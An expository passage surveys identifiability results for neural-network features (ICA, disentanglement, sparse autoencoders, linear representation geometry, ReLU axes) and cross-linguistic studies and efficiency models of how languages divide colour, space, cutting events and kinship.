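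### Curved mixtures

The guarantee disappears if the activations can be any smooth, invertible function of the strengths. In 1952, the statistician Georges Darmois showed how to turn any two variables into two independent ones. For example, we can keep people's height and replace each person's weight with its percentile among people of the same height. People of any given height are spread evenly over the percentiles, so the new variable is independent of height. But we could also keep the weight and replace the height, or start from some mixture of the two. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen generalised the construction in 1999. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result absurd, since independence alone would let any observed variable count as an independent component.

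Extra information can restore uniqueness. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that use the order of observations in time, for example when each source has its own pattern of correlation with its past values. Other proofs use an auxiliary variable, such as a class label, but labels usually reintroduce the human vocabulary that feature-based accounts try to avoid. Using time order avoids this problem, though the method still has to assume that the sources change over time in the way the proof requires.

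Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved a matching limit in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. In a disentangled representation, changing one underlying factor changes only one entry. For any set of independent, continuous factors, they construct a function that mixes them all but leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The function converts each factor to a percentile and then to a position on a standard bell curve, rotates the results, and reverses the two conversions.

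Suppose an image's brightness is at the 84th percentile and the size of the object in it is at the 50th. On a standard bell curve, these percentiles correspond to values of about 1 and 0. A 45-degree rotation changes the values to 0.71 and −0.71, which correspond to the 76th and 24th percentiles. Changing the brightness alone changes both new factors. Yet a generator built on the new factors can produce the same images with the same frequencies, so a method given only the images cannot determine which factors are the original ones.

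Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify good models without labels. They leave open the possibility that disentanglement can work in practice, since the theorem covers arbitrary generators and real data may have structure that a well-chosen assumption can exploit. But the assumption has to suit the data, and researchers cannot fully confirm from the data that it does.

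### Sparse dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders assume that the mixture is linear, which excludes these curved constructions. Because a sparse autoencoder can have more directions than neurons, a uniqueness proof has to cover both the dictionary (the set of directions) and the code (the strength of each direction for a given input).

Whether the code is unique depends on the spark of *D*, the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent. *Position* (2025), a paper that calls for more consistent features from sparse autoencoders, explains that if at most *k* directions are active at once, each state has a unique code when spark(*D*) > 2*k*. If two different such codes gave the same state, subtracting one from the other would give a combination of at most 2*k* columns that adds up to zero. This is impossible because every set of 2*k* columns is linearly independent when spark(*D*) >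 2*k*.

The pentagon of five features in two dimensions has a spark of 3, because any two of its directions are independent and any three are not. A state with one active feature therefore has a unique code if only one feature may be active. If two may be active, a typical state has ten codes, one for each pair of directions, or three if strengths cannot be negative. More dimensions allow more active features, but any 513 directions in a layer of 512 neurons are dependent, so this guarantee covers at most 256 active features.

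Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the same spark condition also makes the dictionary unique if the samples are varied enough. Any dictionary of the same size that reproduces each sample with at most *k* active directions then matches the true one, up to order and scale. The proof is short when *k* = 1. If there is one sample along each direction of the true dictionary, a second dictionary must also reproduce each of these samples with a single direction, so each true direction is a multiple of a direction in the second dictionary. Two true directions cannot be multiples of the same direction, because they would then be multiples of each other, which the spark condition forbids. Since the two dictionaries are the same size, they contain the same directions, up to order and scale.

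For larger *k*, Hillar and Sommer's theorem requires *k* + 1 random samples from every possible set of *k* active directions. A sparse autoencoder with 4,096 units, 40 of them active at a time, is small by current standards, but it has about 3 × 10⁹⁶ such sets, more than any training data could cover. The theorem shows only that this many samples is sufficient, so fewer may be enough.

Uniqueness proofs do not settle whether to divide up the four objects by sparsity or by independence. ICA gives colour and shape, but if we assume that each object needs only one direction from a dictionary of two, and allow negative strengths, Hillar and Sommer's theorem gives *u* and *v*. Both theorems apply because the four objects satisfy the assumptions of each. More inputs could settle the choice. If the layer also processed weaker reds and rounded squares in every combination, most states would lie off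 the *u* and *v* axes, and the sparse description would fail.

Real activations may break the conditions in several ways:

- Two features that always occur together cannot be separated, because a single direction can replace both.
- A narrow feature may occur only with a broader one, as "dog" does with "animal". Experimenters have found that a sparse autoencoder's unit for the broad feature may then stay silent when the narrow one is active, which they call feature absorption.
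- A feature may not be a single direction. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions.
- Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations only approximately, while the classical theorems above assume exact reconstruction.

Researchers also rarely know how many features there are. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves a uniqueness result for the smallest set of features that fits the data, without fixing their number beforehand. The result still requires that each data point contain a limited number of features and that the features' directions be nearly perpendicular. If either condition fails, recovering the features becomes much harder or impossible.

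### Description length

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) compares dictionaries of different sizes by description length, which it defines as the largest number of directions a dictionary needs for any input. In information theory, description length usually means a number of bits, and the two measures can rank dictionaries differently.

Suppose that objects have ten attributes with two values each, and that all 1,024 combinations are equally common.

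| Dictionary | Directions | Most active at once | Bits to specify an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per attribute | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One direction per combination | 1,024 | 1 | 10 |

The second dictionary has the shorter description length in Peng and colleagues' sense, although it only lists the objects. The two description lengths are equal when measured in bits, and the first dictionary takes less space to store. To choose between them, a researcher must decide how heavily to weigh an extra direction in the dictionary against an extra active direction.

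Peng and colleagues prove that this trade-off is limited if the inputs are rich. Suppose the network has *M* features, at most *K* of them active at once, and their directions differ enough for the strengths to be recoverable. The inputs are rich if every set of *K* features occurs together, with strengths that vary too freely to fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional patterns. Then every exact dictionary has a description length of at least *K*, and any exact dictionary with fewer than *M* directions has a description length of at least 2*K*. The inputs in the ten-attribute example are not rich, because each attribute has only two possible strengths, so a dictionary that lists the objects can have a shorter description length.

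Their informal example is a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The word saves effort until the person has to describe a tree with no sidewalk beside it. That takes "sidewalktree" plus a word for the absence of a sidewalk, so separate words for trees and sidewalks would have been better. Someone who never saw one without the other would have no reason to separate them.

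Peng and colleagues call such features atomic. The theorem does not show that networks have them, so Peng and colleagues derived predictions and tested them on two models that turn text into vectors. If atomic features exist, larger sparse autoencoders should contain the common features found in smaller ones. About 70 per cent of the features in autoencoders with roughly 4,000 units had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 units. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of data shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. These results support the theory, but many features had no match, and all the autoencoders were trained to favour sparsity, which may explain part of the agreement.

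### Guarantees for sparse autoencoders

Even if the best dictionary is unique, training may not find it. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that sparse autoencoders recover the true features, and only those, in the limit where features are so rare that an input almost never has more than one. When features are more common, the autoencoder may underestimate a feature's strength or miss the feature altogether. Ordinary text is far from this limit. For example, a headline about Djokovic beating Nadal at Wimbledon involves tennis, two players and a place in England.

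*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses a weaker requirement, that two training runs on the same data give nearly the same dictionary and the same codes. It proves that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable codes. For some dictionaries, two encoders can rebuild the activations equally well but activate different units on some inputs, as the pentagon's multiple codes suggest.

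They also prove that the dictionary and the codes are both nearly unique if the reconstruction error is small and three further conditions hold. The combined set of directions active on any two inputs must be nearly perpendicular. Units must occur in varied enough combinations, so that no two are always active together, and their strengths must vary over a continuous range. Unlike Hillar and Sommer's theorem, this one concerns only combinations that occur in the data, so researchers can estimate from samples how nearly perpendicular the directions are.

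Standard sparse autoencoders can break the perpendicularity condition. In most, strengths can't be negative, so the autoencoder often learns separate units for opposites, with nearly opposite directions. Nelson and colleagues allowed negative strengths, penalised directions that were far from perpendicular, and gave the encoder several steps to find each code. On artificial data with 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, the average similarity between matched directions from different runs rose from 0.61 to 0.999. On activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, the redesigned autoencoder reconstructed them more accurately than the standard one but was slightly less stable. They attribute the lower stability to the difficulty of training the new design.

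If a network has true units, runs that find them must agree, but runs can also agree because they all favor sparse decompositions.

### Angles between directions

Whether two vectors are perpendicular depends on the inner product, a rule for measuring lengths and angles. Researchers often use the Euclidean inner product, but *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that training does not single it out. A language model represents the preceding text as a vector λ and each possible next word as a vector γ, and the probability of a word depends only on the products λᵀγ. Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix *A* and every λ by the transposed inverse of *A* leaves these products unchanged, so the model makes the same predictions even though the angles between its word vectors can change.

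For example, the four objects could be a vocabulary of four words, with colour and shape as coordinates. A transformation that adds the shape coordinate to the colour coordinate leaves the colour direction at (1, 0) but moves the shape direction from (0, 1) to (1, 1), so the angle between them falls from 90 to 45 degrees. Compensating changes to λ keep the predictions the same.

A related problem arises when researchers compare probes with steering vectors, which are vectors added to a model's state to change its behaviour. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that a change of coordinates multiplies a steering vector by *A* and a probe by the transposed inverse of *A*. Although both are lists of the same length, the cosine of the angle between them is meaningless until someone chooses an inner product.

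Park and colleagues use the meanings of concepts to choose an inner product. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" supply all four combinations. The changes from English to French and from English to Russian are not separable, because a word cannot undergo both. A causal inner product is one that makes all causally separable concepts perpendicular. It also makes a concept's probe and its steering vector coincide.

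Assuming that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they derive a family of possible inner products. One member has a simple formula:

⟨*a*, *b*⟩ = *a*ᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ *b*,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the word vectors, with every word counted equally. The family has one free number for each dimension. Park and colleagues set them all to 1 and say that they have no principle for preferring that choice.

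In the four-word example, this formula makes colour and shape perpendicular again after the transformation. It also makes *u* and *v* perpendicular, so it gives no reason to prefer one pair over the other. The definition of separability rules out *u* and *v*, because *v* has to be zero whenever *u* is not. But someone has to propose the concepts before testing whether they are separable, and in practice the proposals come from human vocabulary.

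Park and colleagues tested the formula on 27 concepts in LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. For 26 of them, the word pairs for a given concept, such as "king" and "queen", differed in roughly the same direction. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular, but those for related concepts, such as two verb forms, were less so. Adding the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of "Long live the" made "queen" the most likely next word instead of "king". These experiments used only the model's final representation, not its intermediate layers.

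*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) objects that this kind of perpendicularity appears almost everywhere, even where it should not. Random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and rescaling by the covariance can increase the effect. The right angles are therefore weak evidence for the causal inner product. The change from "king" to "queen" is better evidence that the vector captures gender, since a random vector would probably not produce it.

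Some properties do not depend on the inner product. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, describes a theorem from 2024 about models whose probabilities match on every text. Under certain conditions, a linear property holds in all of these models or in none. So a model's predictions can determine whether a concept has a linear representation, even though they do not determine the angle between two concepts.

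### The axes that neurons single out

Far fewer changes of coordinates preserve the computation inside a layer with a ReLU. In the four-object example, later weights could not undo the rotation of the axes. A short argument covers every linear transformation.

Let *z* be the list of inputs to the ReLUs. Suppose we can mix the inputs with an invertible matrix *R* and correct for it afterwards with a matrix *Q*, so that ReLU(*Rz*) = *Q* ReLU(*z*) for every *z*. If one input is negative and the others are zero, ReLU(*z*) is zero, so *Rz* cannot have any positive entries. *R* therefore has no negative entries. Now suppose some row of *R* mixes two inputs, with positive weights *a* and *b*. Set the first input to 1, the second to −*t* and the rest to zero. ReLU(*z*) is the same for every positive *t*, but the output for this row is max(0, *a* − *bt*), which falls to zero as *t* grows, so no *Q*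 can correct for the mixing. Since *R* is invertible, each row must have exactly one positive entry, so *R* can only reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number.

The neurons' axes are thus unique up to order and scale, with no assumption about independence, sparsity or human concepts. This is the most neutral of the uniqueness results, but it reveals little about what the network represents. The next layer takes weighted sums of neurons, so the network can still use a property that is spread over many neurons. The result also doesn't apply to the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a language model adds its output, because no ReLU acts directly on its coordinates.

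Yao and colleagues propose as a general rule that a claim about what a model represents should hold for every setting of the weights that computes the same function. Standard attention layers, which move information between words, compare vectors called queries and keys. A change to the keys can offset any invertible transformation of the queries, so claims about angles among the keys fail the rule. In a ReLU layer, the claim that some neuron responds to curves passes, but a claim about the angle between two directions that run across several neurons usually fails, because rescaling the neurons changes the angle.

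One objection is that training produces a single set of weights, and the angles in that network are facts about it. Yao and colleagues agree, but argue that anyone who wants to generalise from those angles must first show that they recur across training runs.

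## Field studies of how languages divide the same domain

Linguists can compare languages much as researchers compare training runs, because speakers of thousands of languages have divided up the same colours, bodies and everyday actions. The hard part is comparing these divisions without using one language's words as the standard for the others.

Haspelmath (2022), in *Complexity of word meanings*, gives an example from five European languages.

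| Language | Paper bag | Sturdier bag | Pocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | paket | sumka | karman |
| English | bag | bag | pocket |
| French | sac | sac | poche |
| German | Tüte | Tasche | Tasche |
| Dutch | zak | zak | zak |

To an English speaker, the German word *Tasche* seems to have two meanings, "bag" and "pocket", just as *bag* seems to a German speaker to mean both "Tüte" and "Tasche". Each speaker probably notices only one meaning in their own word.

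### Showing everyone the same things

Linguists can avoid favouring one language's categories by showing speakers of each language the same set of stimuli, such as colour chips, drawings or film clips, and recording what each person calls each item. The items to which speakers apply a word make up its extension. Linguists can then compare extensions across languages without translating the words.

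The fixed set is an etic grid. *Semantic typology* (Moore, Donelson and colleagues, 2015) gives the International Phonetic Alphabet as the best-known example. Its vowel chart sorts the vowels of any language by how far forward the tongue is, how open the mouth is and whether the lips are rounded.

A word's extension is only part of its meaning. Two people might apply *chop* to the same clips, one because of the blade and the other because of the swing. Linguists call the rule behind the extension the word's intension, and an etic grid provides only indirect evidence about it.

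### Colour chips

Brent Berlin and Paul Kay began this kind of work on colour in the late 1960s. According to Koptjevskaja-Tamm, Rakhilina and Vanhove, in *The semantics of lexical typology* (2015), they gave their students charts of colours from the Munsell system, a standard system that orders colours by hue, lightness and purity. The students asked speakers of different languages in the San Francisco Bay area which colours their colour words covered.

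The World Color Survey later extended the method to 110 languages, mostly spoken by small communities without industry or writing. About 25 speakers of each language named the colours of 330 chips, as Beekhuizen (2017) reports in *Exemplar semantics through parallel corpora*. Of these chips, 320 form a grid of 8 levels of lightness by 40 hues, and the other ten run from black to white. Some of the languages have three basic colour terms and others have eleven.

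Berlin and Kay's original theory (1969) held that each basic colour term had one best example, and that languages gained terms in a largely fixed order that began with black and white. Kay and Chad McDaniel revised this in 1978 to allow terms with several best examples. *'Natural Concepts' in the Spatial Topological Domain* (Levinson and Meira, 2003) illustrates the revision with Dani, a language of New Guinea with two basic colour terms. Speakers may choose white, red or yellow as the best example of one term, and black, green or blue for the other. The terms are therefore closer to "warm" and "cool" than to "white" and "black". In a system with three terms, white has its own term, while red and yellow share one. Further terms divide the remaining groups until each of the six colours has its own. Terms for blends, such as *brown*, come later.

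These combined terms always cover neighbouring colours. No known language has a single word for yellow and purple, and any word that covers both green and blue also covers the hues between them. The borders vary widely but not at random, and later researchers have tried to explain the pattern by scoring colour systems for efficiency. Levinson found that the colour terms of some languages leave large gaps, so a colour vocabulary need not be a partition in the strict sense.

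### Words for "in", "on" and "under"

When linguists began to compare colour terms, they could use an accepted set of coordinates for colours, but no such set existed for spatial relations. Many linguists and psychologists assumed instead that everyone shares a few simple spatial concepts, such as IN, ON and UNDER, and that children only have to learn their language's words for them.

Levinson and Meira tested this assumption with 71 line drawings, each showing one object in relation to another, such as a cup on a table or a ring on a finger. Their team asked speakers of nine unrelated languages (Basque, Dutch, Ewe, Lao, Lavukaleve, Tiriyó, Trumai, Yélî Dnye and Yukatek) where the first object was. The number of speakers ranged from 1 for Lavukaleve to 26 for Basque. The team recorded the adpositions (prepositions like *on* and similar words that follow the noun) in the answers.

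Comparing just four languages was enough to refute Levinson and Meira's initial hypothesis that all languages agree on the core of each category, even if they differ at the edges. Among the drawings that English speakers would describe with *in* or *on*, no two were grouped together in all four languages. The only group of three drawings they agreed on was for "under". Tiriyó, a language of Brazil and Surinam, had sixteen adpositions for the drawings. One means "in water", another describes something that hangs down on both sides of its support, and the one with the widest range means roughly "attached to". Speakers can use it even for chewing gum stuck to the top of a table.

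A weaker hypothesis is that languages divide the same underlying space at different borders, as they do for colour. If so, it should be possible to arrange the drawings so that every word covers one unbroken area. In the best two-dimensional arrangement that Levinson and Meira could find, two Lavukaleve words and one Yukatek word still covered separate areas. They could not rule out a better one, because 71 drawings can be ordered in about 8.5 × 10¹⁰¹ ways. More dimensions would make this easier, but with enough of them every drawing can be next to every other, so even a random set of drawings forms an unbroken area.

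Melissa Bowerman and Eric Pederson had more success with part of the same domain. They compared about forty languages and found that the drawings between clear cases of "in" and clear cases of "on" form a scale. For example, speakers who use their word for "on" to describe a ring on a finger also use it to describe a picture on a wall.

Levinson and Meira's weakest hypothesis was statistical. It proposed that the domain has attractors, which are categories that languages tend to have but can do without. To test it, they calculated how differently each language treats each pair of drawings:

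*D* = (*N* − *s*)/*N*,

where *N* is the number of adpositions in the language and *s* is the number that speakers used for both drawings. Tiriyó speakers used two of their sixteen adpositions for both drawings in one pair, so *D* was 14/16, or 0.875. Levinson and Meira added up the values for all nine languages and used multidimensional scaling, a method that turns a table of differences into a map with similar items close together.

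The drawings formed clusters for attachment, for containment, for "on" and "over" together, and for "under" and "near" together. Things on top of raised objects, such as a man on a roof, formed another cluster. These results support the idea of attractors, but the borders between clusters depend on the sample. Without Basque, the cluster for "under" and "near" merges with the one for containment. The formula also gives more weight to languages with few adpositions. One shared word lowers *D* to 0.75 in a language with four adpositions, but only to about 0.94 in Tiriyó.

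This method avoids the result of Watanabe's theorem because it counts only the classes of drawings that have a word in one of the nine languages, rather than all 2⁷¹ possible classes. The history of those languages determines which classes count, so the method relies on a broader version of the entrenchment that Goodman used to exclude "grue".

Levinson and Meira doubt that attractors have to be innate. Australian hunter-gatherers traditionally made little use of containers apart from flattish trays, and Australian languages often have a single word for "in" and "under". People everywhere also live with gravity, which may explain some of the agreement across languages.

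### Cutting and breaking

*The semantic categories of cutting and breaking events* (Majid, Bowerman and colleagues, 2007) applied the method to verbs. The researchers showed 61 short clips to speakers of 28 languages, an average of three per language. Most clips showed someone damaging an object, for example by slicing a carrot, tearing cloth or smashing a plate. Others showed actions such as opening a book or peeling a banana, in case some languages grouped these with cutting and breaking.

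For each language, Majid and colleagues counted two clips as similar if at least one speaker used the same verb for both, and as different otherwise. This gave a table of 1,830 pairs for each language. They then applied correspondence analysis, which finds the main dimensions along which the clips differ. In the first analysis, opening, peeling and taking things apart separated from cutting and breaking. When they left those clips out, three dimensions stood out:

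- How predictable the place of separation is. It is very predictable when someone slices a carrot with a knife, and unpredictable when someone hits a plate with a hammer.
- Whether the action is tearing by hand, for which many of the languages have a special verb.
- Whether someone snaps a long object or smashes a rigid one.

Languages divide the first dimension in different places. Sranan, a creole of Suriname, has verbs that come from English *cut* and *break*, but the boundary between their meanings is in a different place than in English.

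| Clip | English | Sranan |
|---|---|---|
| Slicing a carrot with a knife | cut | koti |
| Breaking a thread by hand | break | koti |
| Breaking a pot with a hammer | break | broko |

English speakers choose a verb mainly by whether there is a blade, and Sranan speakers mainly by whether the break is clean. Speakers of Yélî Dnye described all the clips with three verbs, while speakers of Tzeltal, a Mayan language, used more than fifty.

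Despite these differences, the dimensions for individual languages resembled those for the pooled data, with average correlations of 0.83, 0.79 and 0.62. The scoring rule may have influenced this result, because if even one speaker used a broad verb like *break* for many clips, those clips all counted as similar.

Moore and colleagues raise the more basic concern that the pooled dimensions may not be part of any verb's meaning. Speakers may attend only to the object and the tool, which together determine how predictable the break is. The same doubt applies to directions that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a network, because a direction can summarise the activations well even if the network does not use it.

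Agreement also depends on the domain. Majid and Levinson, in *Quantifying semantic regularity across languages* (2007), report much more variation in how languages describe reciprocal events, in which people do something to each other. Majid, Jordan and Dunn, in *Semantic systems in closely related languages* (2015), compared four domains in 12 Germanic languages, with at least 20 speakers of each. Words for colours and body parts were the most alike, words for containers varied somewhat, and spatial words varied most. The spatial result is surprising because many linguists had expected small grammatical words to have the most uniform meanings. Agreement about colour is therefore not a good guide to agreement in other domains.

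### What each approach takes as given

Etic grids are one of four approaches that Koptjevskaja-Tamm and colleagues compare. All four start from a list that somebody has to supply.

Componential analysis, which described a stallion as a male adult horse, starts from a list of features. It has been most useful for family terms. A sibling can be male or female and older or younger, and the person they are related to can also be male or female. These three features produce eight kinds of sibling, which can be divided among words in 4,140 ways. In 1967, Sara Nerlove and Kimball Romney compared the sibling terms of 245 languages and found only 12 of these divisions in more than one language. The most common, in 78 languages, had separate words for older brothers, younger brothers, older sisters and younger sisters. The English division into brothers and sisters occurred in only 21 languages.

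Few other domains are this orderly. In cooking, for instance, the source of heat matters less when the food is in water, so the features are not independent. Definitions built from features can also be circular. Anna Wierzbicka objects that analysts define "mother" using the feature "ascending generation", which makes sense only to someone who already understands parenthood.

Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard's natural semantic metalanguage starts from semantic primes, simple meanings such as WANT that they believe every language can express. Their list had 64 primes when Koptjevskaja-Tamm and colleagues wrote. Wierzbicka and Goddard use the primes to paraphrase more complicated words, and the method has been especially informative about emotions, which are hard to show in a picture. But it is not clear that every language has a word for each prime. Russian has two verbs for wanting, and each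 has connotations that the prime should lack. The paraphrases can also be too coarse. Goddard paraphrases *break* partly as the object no longer being one thing afterwards, and Majid and colleagues object that this does not distinguish the ways an object can come apart.

Etic grids start from a list of stimuli. Researchers who use them assume that the stimuli cover the whole domain and that a word's extension is a good guide to its meaning. They can collect names for the stimuli without a theory of meaning, and others can repeat the procedure in different places. The approach works poorly for pain, possession and other things that are hard to show in a picture or clip.

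A group in Moscow developed combinatorial analysis, which starts from a list of contexts. The researchers look in dictionaries and collections of texts to see which words combine with which, and ask native speakers about the rest. English speakers use *old* for shoes, people, a previous address and ancient myths. Some other languages, including Quechua and Malagasy, have a different adjective for each of these uses. The group assumes that a word's meaning explains which words it can combine with. This approach takes more account of ordinary usage than an etic grid does, but it requires good records, which most languages lack.

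### Lucy's objection

In 1997, John Lucy argued that Berlin and Kay's grid of colour chips largely determined what they could find. If the chips differ only in colour, every word that speakers apply to them will look like a colour word. If a word also depends on whether a plant is fresh or dried, for instance, the results will miss that part of its meaning. People also rarely name isolated chips in everyday life.

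Koptjevskaja-Tamm and colleagues give examples of colour words that studies using colour chips can miss. English speakers use *blond* mainly for human hair and *bay* for horses. *Buryj* was once the usual Russian word for brown. Russian speakers have now almost completely replaced it with *koričnevyj*, but still use *buryj* for dirt and animal fur. A researcher using colour chips could overlook *buryj* and misunderstand how the Russian colour vocabulary developed.

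Levinson and Meira accept that researchers tend to choose a grid that contains the distinctions of their own language. They think pilot studies and experienced fieldworkers can reduce this danger, and that the alternatives are worse. Their own drawings came from a project that had already worked on several non-Indo-European languages. Majid and colleagues looked for distinctions outside familiar European languages and used children's mistakes. One child learning English, for example, said "open" for breaking a leg off a doll. Such mistakes suggest similarities that adult vocabulary does not reflect.

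Moore and colleagues also advise researchers not to confuse the range of stimuli a word covers with its full extension, to compare their results with natural speech, and to revise the grid and repeat the study when they learn more about the languages.

These replies partly succeed. The spatial drawings showed that attachment is an important category in many languages, although theories based on European languages had not predicted it. But Tiriyó speakers used their word for "in water" for only two of the 71 drawings. If the booklet had left those out, the study would have missed the category. A grid can reveal an unfamiliar distinction only if the stimuli differ in the relevant way. The same limit applies to the inputs researchers choose for testing a network's units.

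Another way to avoid a grid is to compare translations of the same text. *A Crosslingual Investigation of Conceptualization in 1335 Languages* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2023) did this on a scale that fieldwork could hardly match. In one example, Swahili has a single concept for "belly" and "womb". Translations include abstract words and show how often people use each one, but the text still limits what researchers can find. Beekhuizen selected passages from film subtitles in 30 languages by searching for English words such as *somebody* and *anything*.

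### Meanings as tools for comparison

Lucy's objection is most serious for anyone who believes that the items on a grid are concepts speakers have. Haspelmath rejects that belief in *Coexpression and synexpression patterns across languages* (2023). He calls the items "comparison meanings" and regards them as tools that linguists make, not as parts of any language.

German speakers say *gehen* for going on foot and *fahren* for going by vehicle, while English speakers can say *go* for both. A linguist who compares the two languages needs both meanings, even though English *go* has just one, moving in some direction. Haspelmath lets linguists use anything as a comparison meaning, such as a picture, a definition, a sentence in a translated text or a typical context, provided that they identify it in the same way for every language.

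This kind of neutrality is modest, and easier to achieve than a grid that presupposes nothing. A ruler marked in centimetres can compare two tables that carpenters built in inches. Researchers could similarly compare two networks on a fixed set of inputs without claiming that either network represents the categories in that set. But Haspelmath doesn't claim that comparison meanings match a language's own categories, so they cannot settle which division a language or a network uses. The choice of comparison meanings also affects how different two languages appear. If a linguist used only the three columns for bags and pockets, French and English would look identical.

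### Semantic maps

Semantic maps give researchers a rule for choosing which meanings to compare. Each node in a map stands for a meaning, and lines connect meanings that languages often express with the same word. Koptjevskaja-Tamm and colleagues describe a small map for "cold".

| Language | Cold to the touch | Cold weather | Feeling cold |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | cold | cold | cold |
| Palula | taátu | húluk | húluk |
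| Kamang | kamal | kamal | faatei |
| Armenian | saŕn | c'urt | mrsum |

The map is a line with cold weather between touch and feeling. *New avenues and challenges in semantic map research* (Georgakopoulos and Polis, 2022) explains that every word on such a map must cover a connected set of nodes, and that the map should have as few lines as possible. This map needs no line between touch and feeling, so it predicts that any word for both will also cover the weather, though a single word from a new language could refute this. The requirement that nodes be connected resembles Gärdenfors's convex regions, but it needs only connections, not distances.

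Linguists split a node in two only if some language in the sample has different words for the two meanings. If English were the only language, "cold" would be one node. Palula speakers distinguish cold to the touch from the rest, and Kamang speakers distinguish feeling cold from the rest. Together, these distinctions produce three nodes, although neither language has more than two words for them.

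This rule has advantages as a criterion for a partition. It gives no language special status, the order in which linguists study the languages doesn't matter, and anyone can check a proposed split against the data. It also justifies distinctions that speakers of the researcher's own language don't make.

However, the rule favours the finest division that any language supports, because adding a language can split nodes but never merge them. With enough languages as rich in verbs as Tzeltal, almost every clip of cutting and breaking could become its own node. The result would resemble the dictionary with one direction per object. The rule also gives a split found in one language the same weight as a split found in a thousand.

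Researchers also have to decide whether two words differ in meaning. Haspelmath's map of indefinite pronouns has nine nodes, one of which is direct negation. English speakers say *nobody* in "Nobody wants to be alone" but *anyone* in "I don't see anyone", and both sentences belong to that node. The rule requires splitting the node if the words differ in meaning, but not if the difference is only grammatical. Beekhuizen compared the nine nodes with the way people used pronouns in subtitles and found that the nodes only roughly matched the clusters in usage. Some languages used different words for different parts of the same node.

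Linguists often don't follow the rule. Georgakopoulos and Polis note that many maps use traditional grammatical categories or ready-made lists of concepts, and that one widely used list has an obvious European bias. They used that list themselves to study emotion words. Of 15,201 words for 23 emotion concepts, only 223 expressed more than one concept and so could help connect the map.

The connections can be misleading too. Their map linked "choose" and "hate" because a database had given the same spelling to different words in two Bantu languages. Two meanings can also share a word because of borrowing or because unrelated words came to sound alike. Georgakopoulos and Polis dealt with this by removing rare connections from their map of a larger set of emotion concepts. Without the rarest ones, the map still agreed with 95 per cent of the cases in which a word had several meanings. A stricter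 cut-off made the map much simpler but lowered the agreement to 89 per cent. Researchers have to decide how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map, because the data do not determine which cut-off is best.

Even a perfect map would be neutral only between human languages. Its nodes might reflect bodies, senses and needs that all speakers share and a network lacks. Researchers could instead treat networks as the languages, and separate two inputs whenever some network represents them differently. But activations are continuous, unlike words, so almost any two inputs produce slightly different activations, and this rule would put nearly every input in its own cell. To avoid that, researchers would have to decide how large a difference counts, and the answer would depend on the scale chosen for each neuron.

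## Computational models that score category systems for efficiency

Researchers who study efficient communication ask whether each distinction a language makes is useful enough to justify the complexity it adds. A simpler category system is easier to learn, but a more informative one is more useful because listeners can infer more from a word about what the speaker has in mind. A single word for all colours would be useless, but nobody could learn separate words for a million shades. If languages come close to the best possible compromise between simplicity and informativeness, researchers could use that compromise as a partitioning criterion that does not come from any one language.

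### Compact colour categories

Regier, Kay and Khetarpal (2007), in *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space*, tested a simple version of this idea on the colour chips of the World Color Survey. They placed the chips in CIELAB, a three-dimensional space in which the distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. They gave each pair of chips at distance *d* a similarity of exp(−0.001*d*²). To score a category system, they added up the similarity of every pair in the same category and 1 minus the similarity of every pair in different categories, so the score is highest when categories are compact and far apart.

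The constant 0.001 is a choice. With this value, two chips less than about 26 units from each other add more to the score if they are in the same category than if they are in different ones. A larger constant would shorten that distance and favour smaller categories.

Regier and colleagues' program started from random partitions and moved one chip at a time to whichever category raised the score most. With three, four, five or six categories, the best partitions it found looked much like those of real languages. The researchers had to set the number of categories themselves. The best score rose from 39,839 for three categories to 47,063 for six, so choosing by score alone would have meant choosing six.

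Such a resemblance might show only that languages group neighbouring colours. To rule this out, Regier and colleagues used a rotation test. They shifted every name on a language's colour map by the same number of steps around the hue circle, so that the word for red might cover oranges and the word for green might cover blues. The shifted system has the same number of categories, with the same shapes on the colour chart. It would also get the same score in a perfectly regular colour space, but in CIELAB the strongest reds and yellows stick out, while the blues and greens form dents. If real systems score higher than their rotated versions, their borders must fit these irregularities.

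The score predicts actual colour categories less well when there are more of them. Jraissati and Douven (2017), in *Does optimal partitioning of color space account for universal color categorization?*, searched for the best partition into eleven categories, the number of basic colour terms in French and English. The best partition had no category for red and split the colours that French speakers call *rouge* between an orange category and a dark purple one. It also had separate categories for cyan and teal, which French does not. Even with three categories, a partition with a yellow-green category instead of a red one scored almost as well as the best. Jraissati and Douven conclude that other criteria become important as colour vocabularies grow.

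### Kinship terms

In 2012, Charles Kemp and Terry Regier applied the idea to family terms, which have no perceptual space to measure. They drew family trees with 56 relatives of a woman and a man. There are about 10⁵⁵ ways to divide these relatives into categories, and the 487 languages with complete data used 410 of them.

Kemp and Regier measured informativeness by how much a listener still has to find out after hearing a word. If speakers mention relative *i* with probability *pᵢ*, the extra information needed to identify that relative is

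*cᵢ* = −log₂(*pᵢ* / Σ*pⱼ*),

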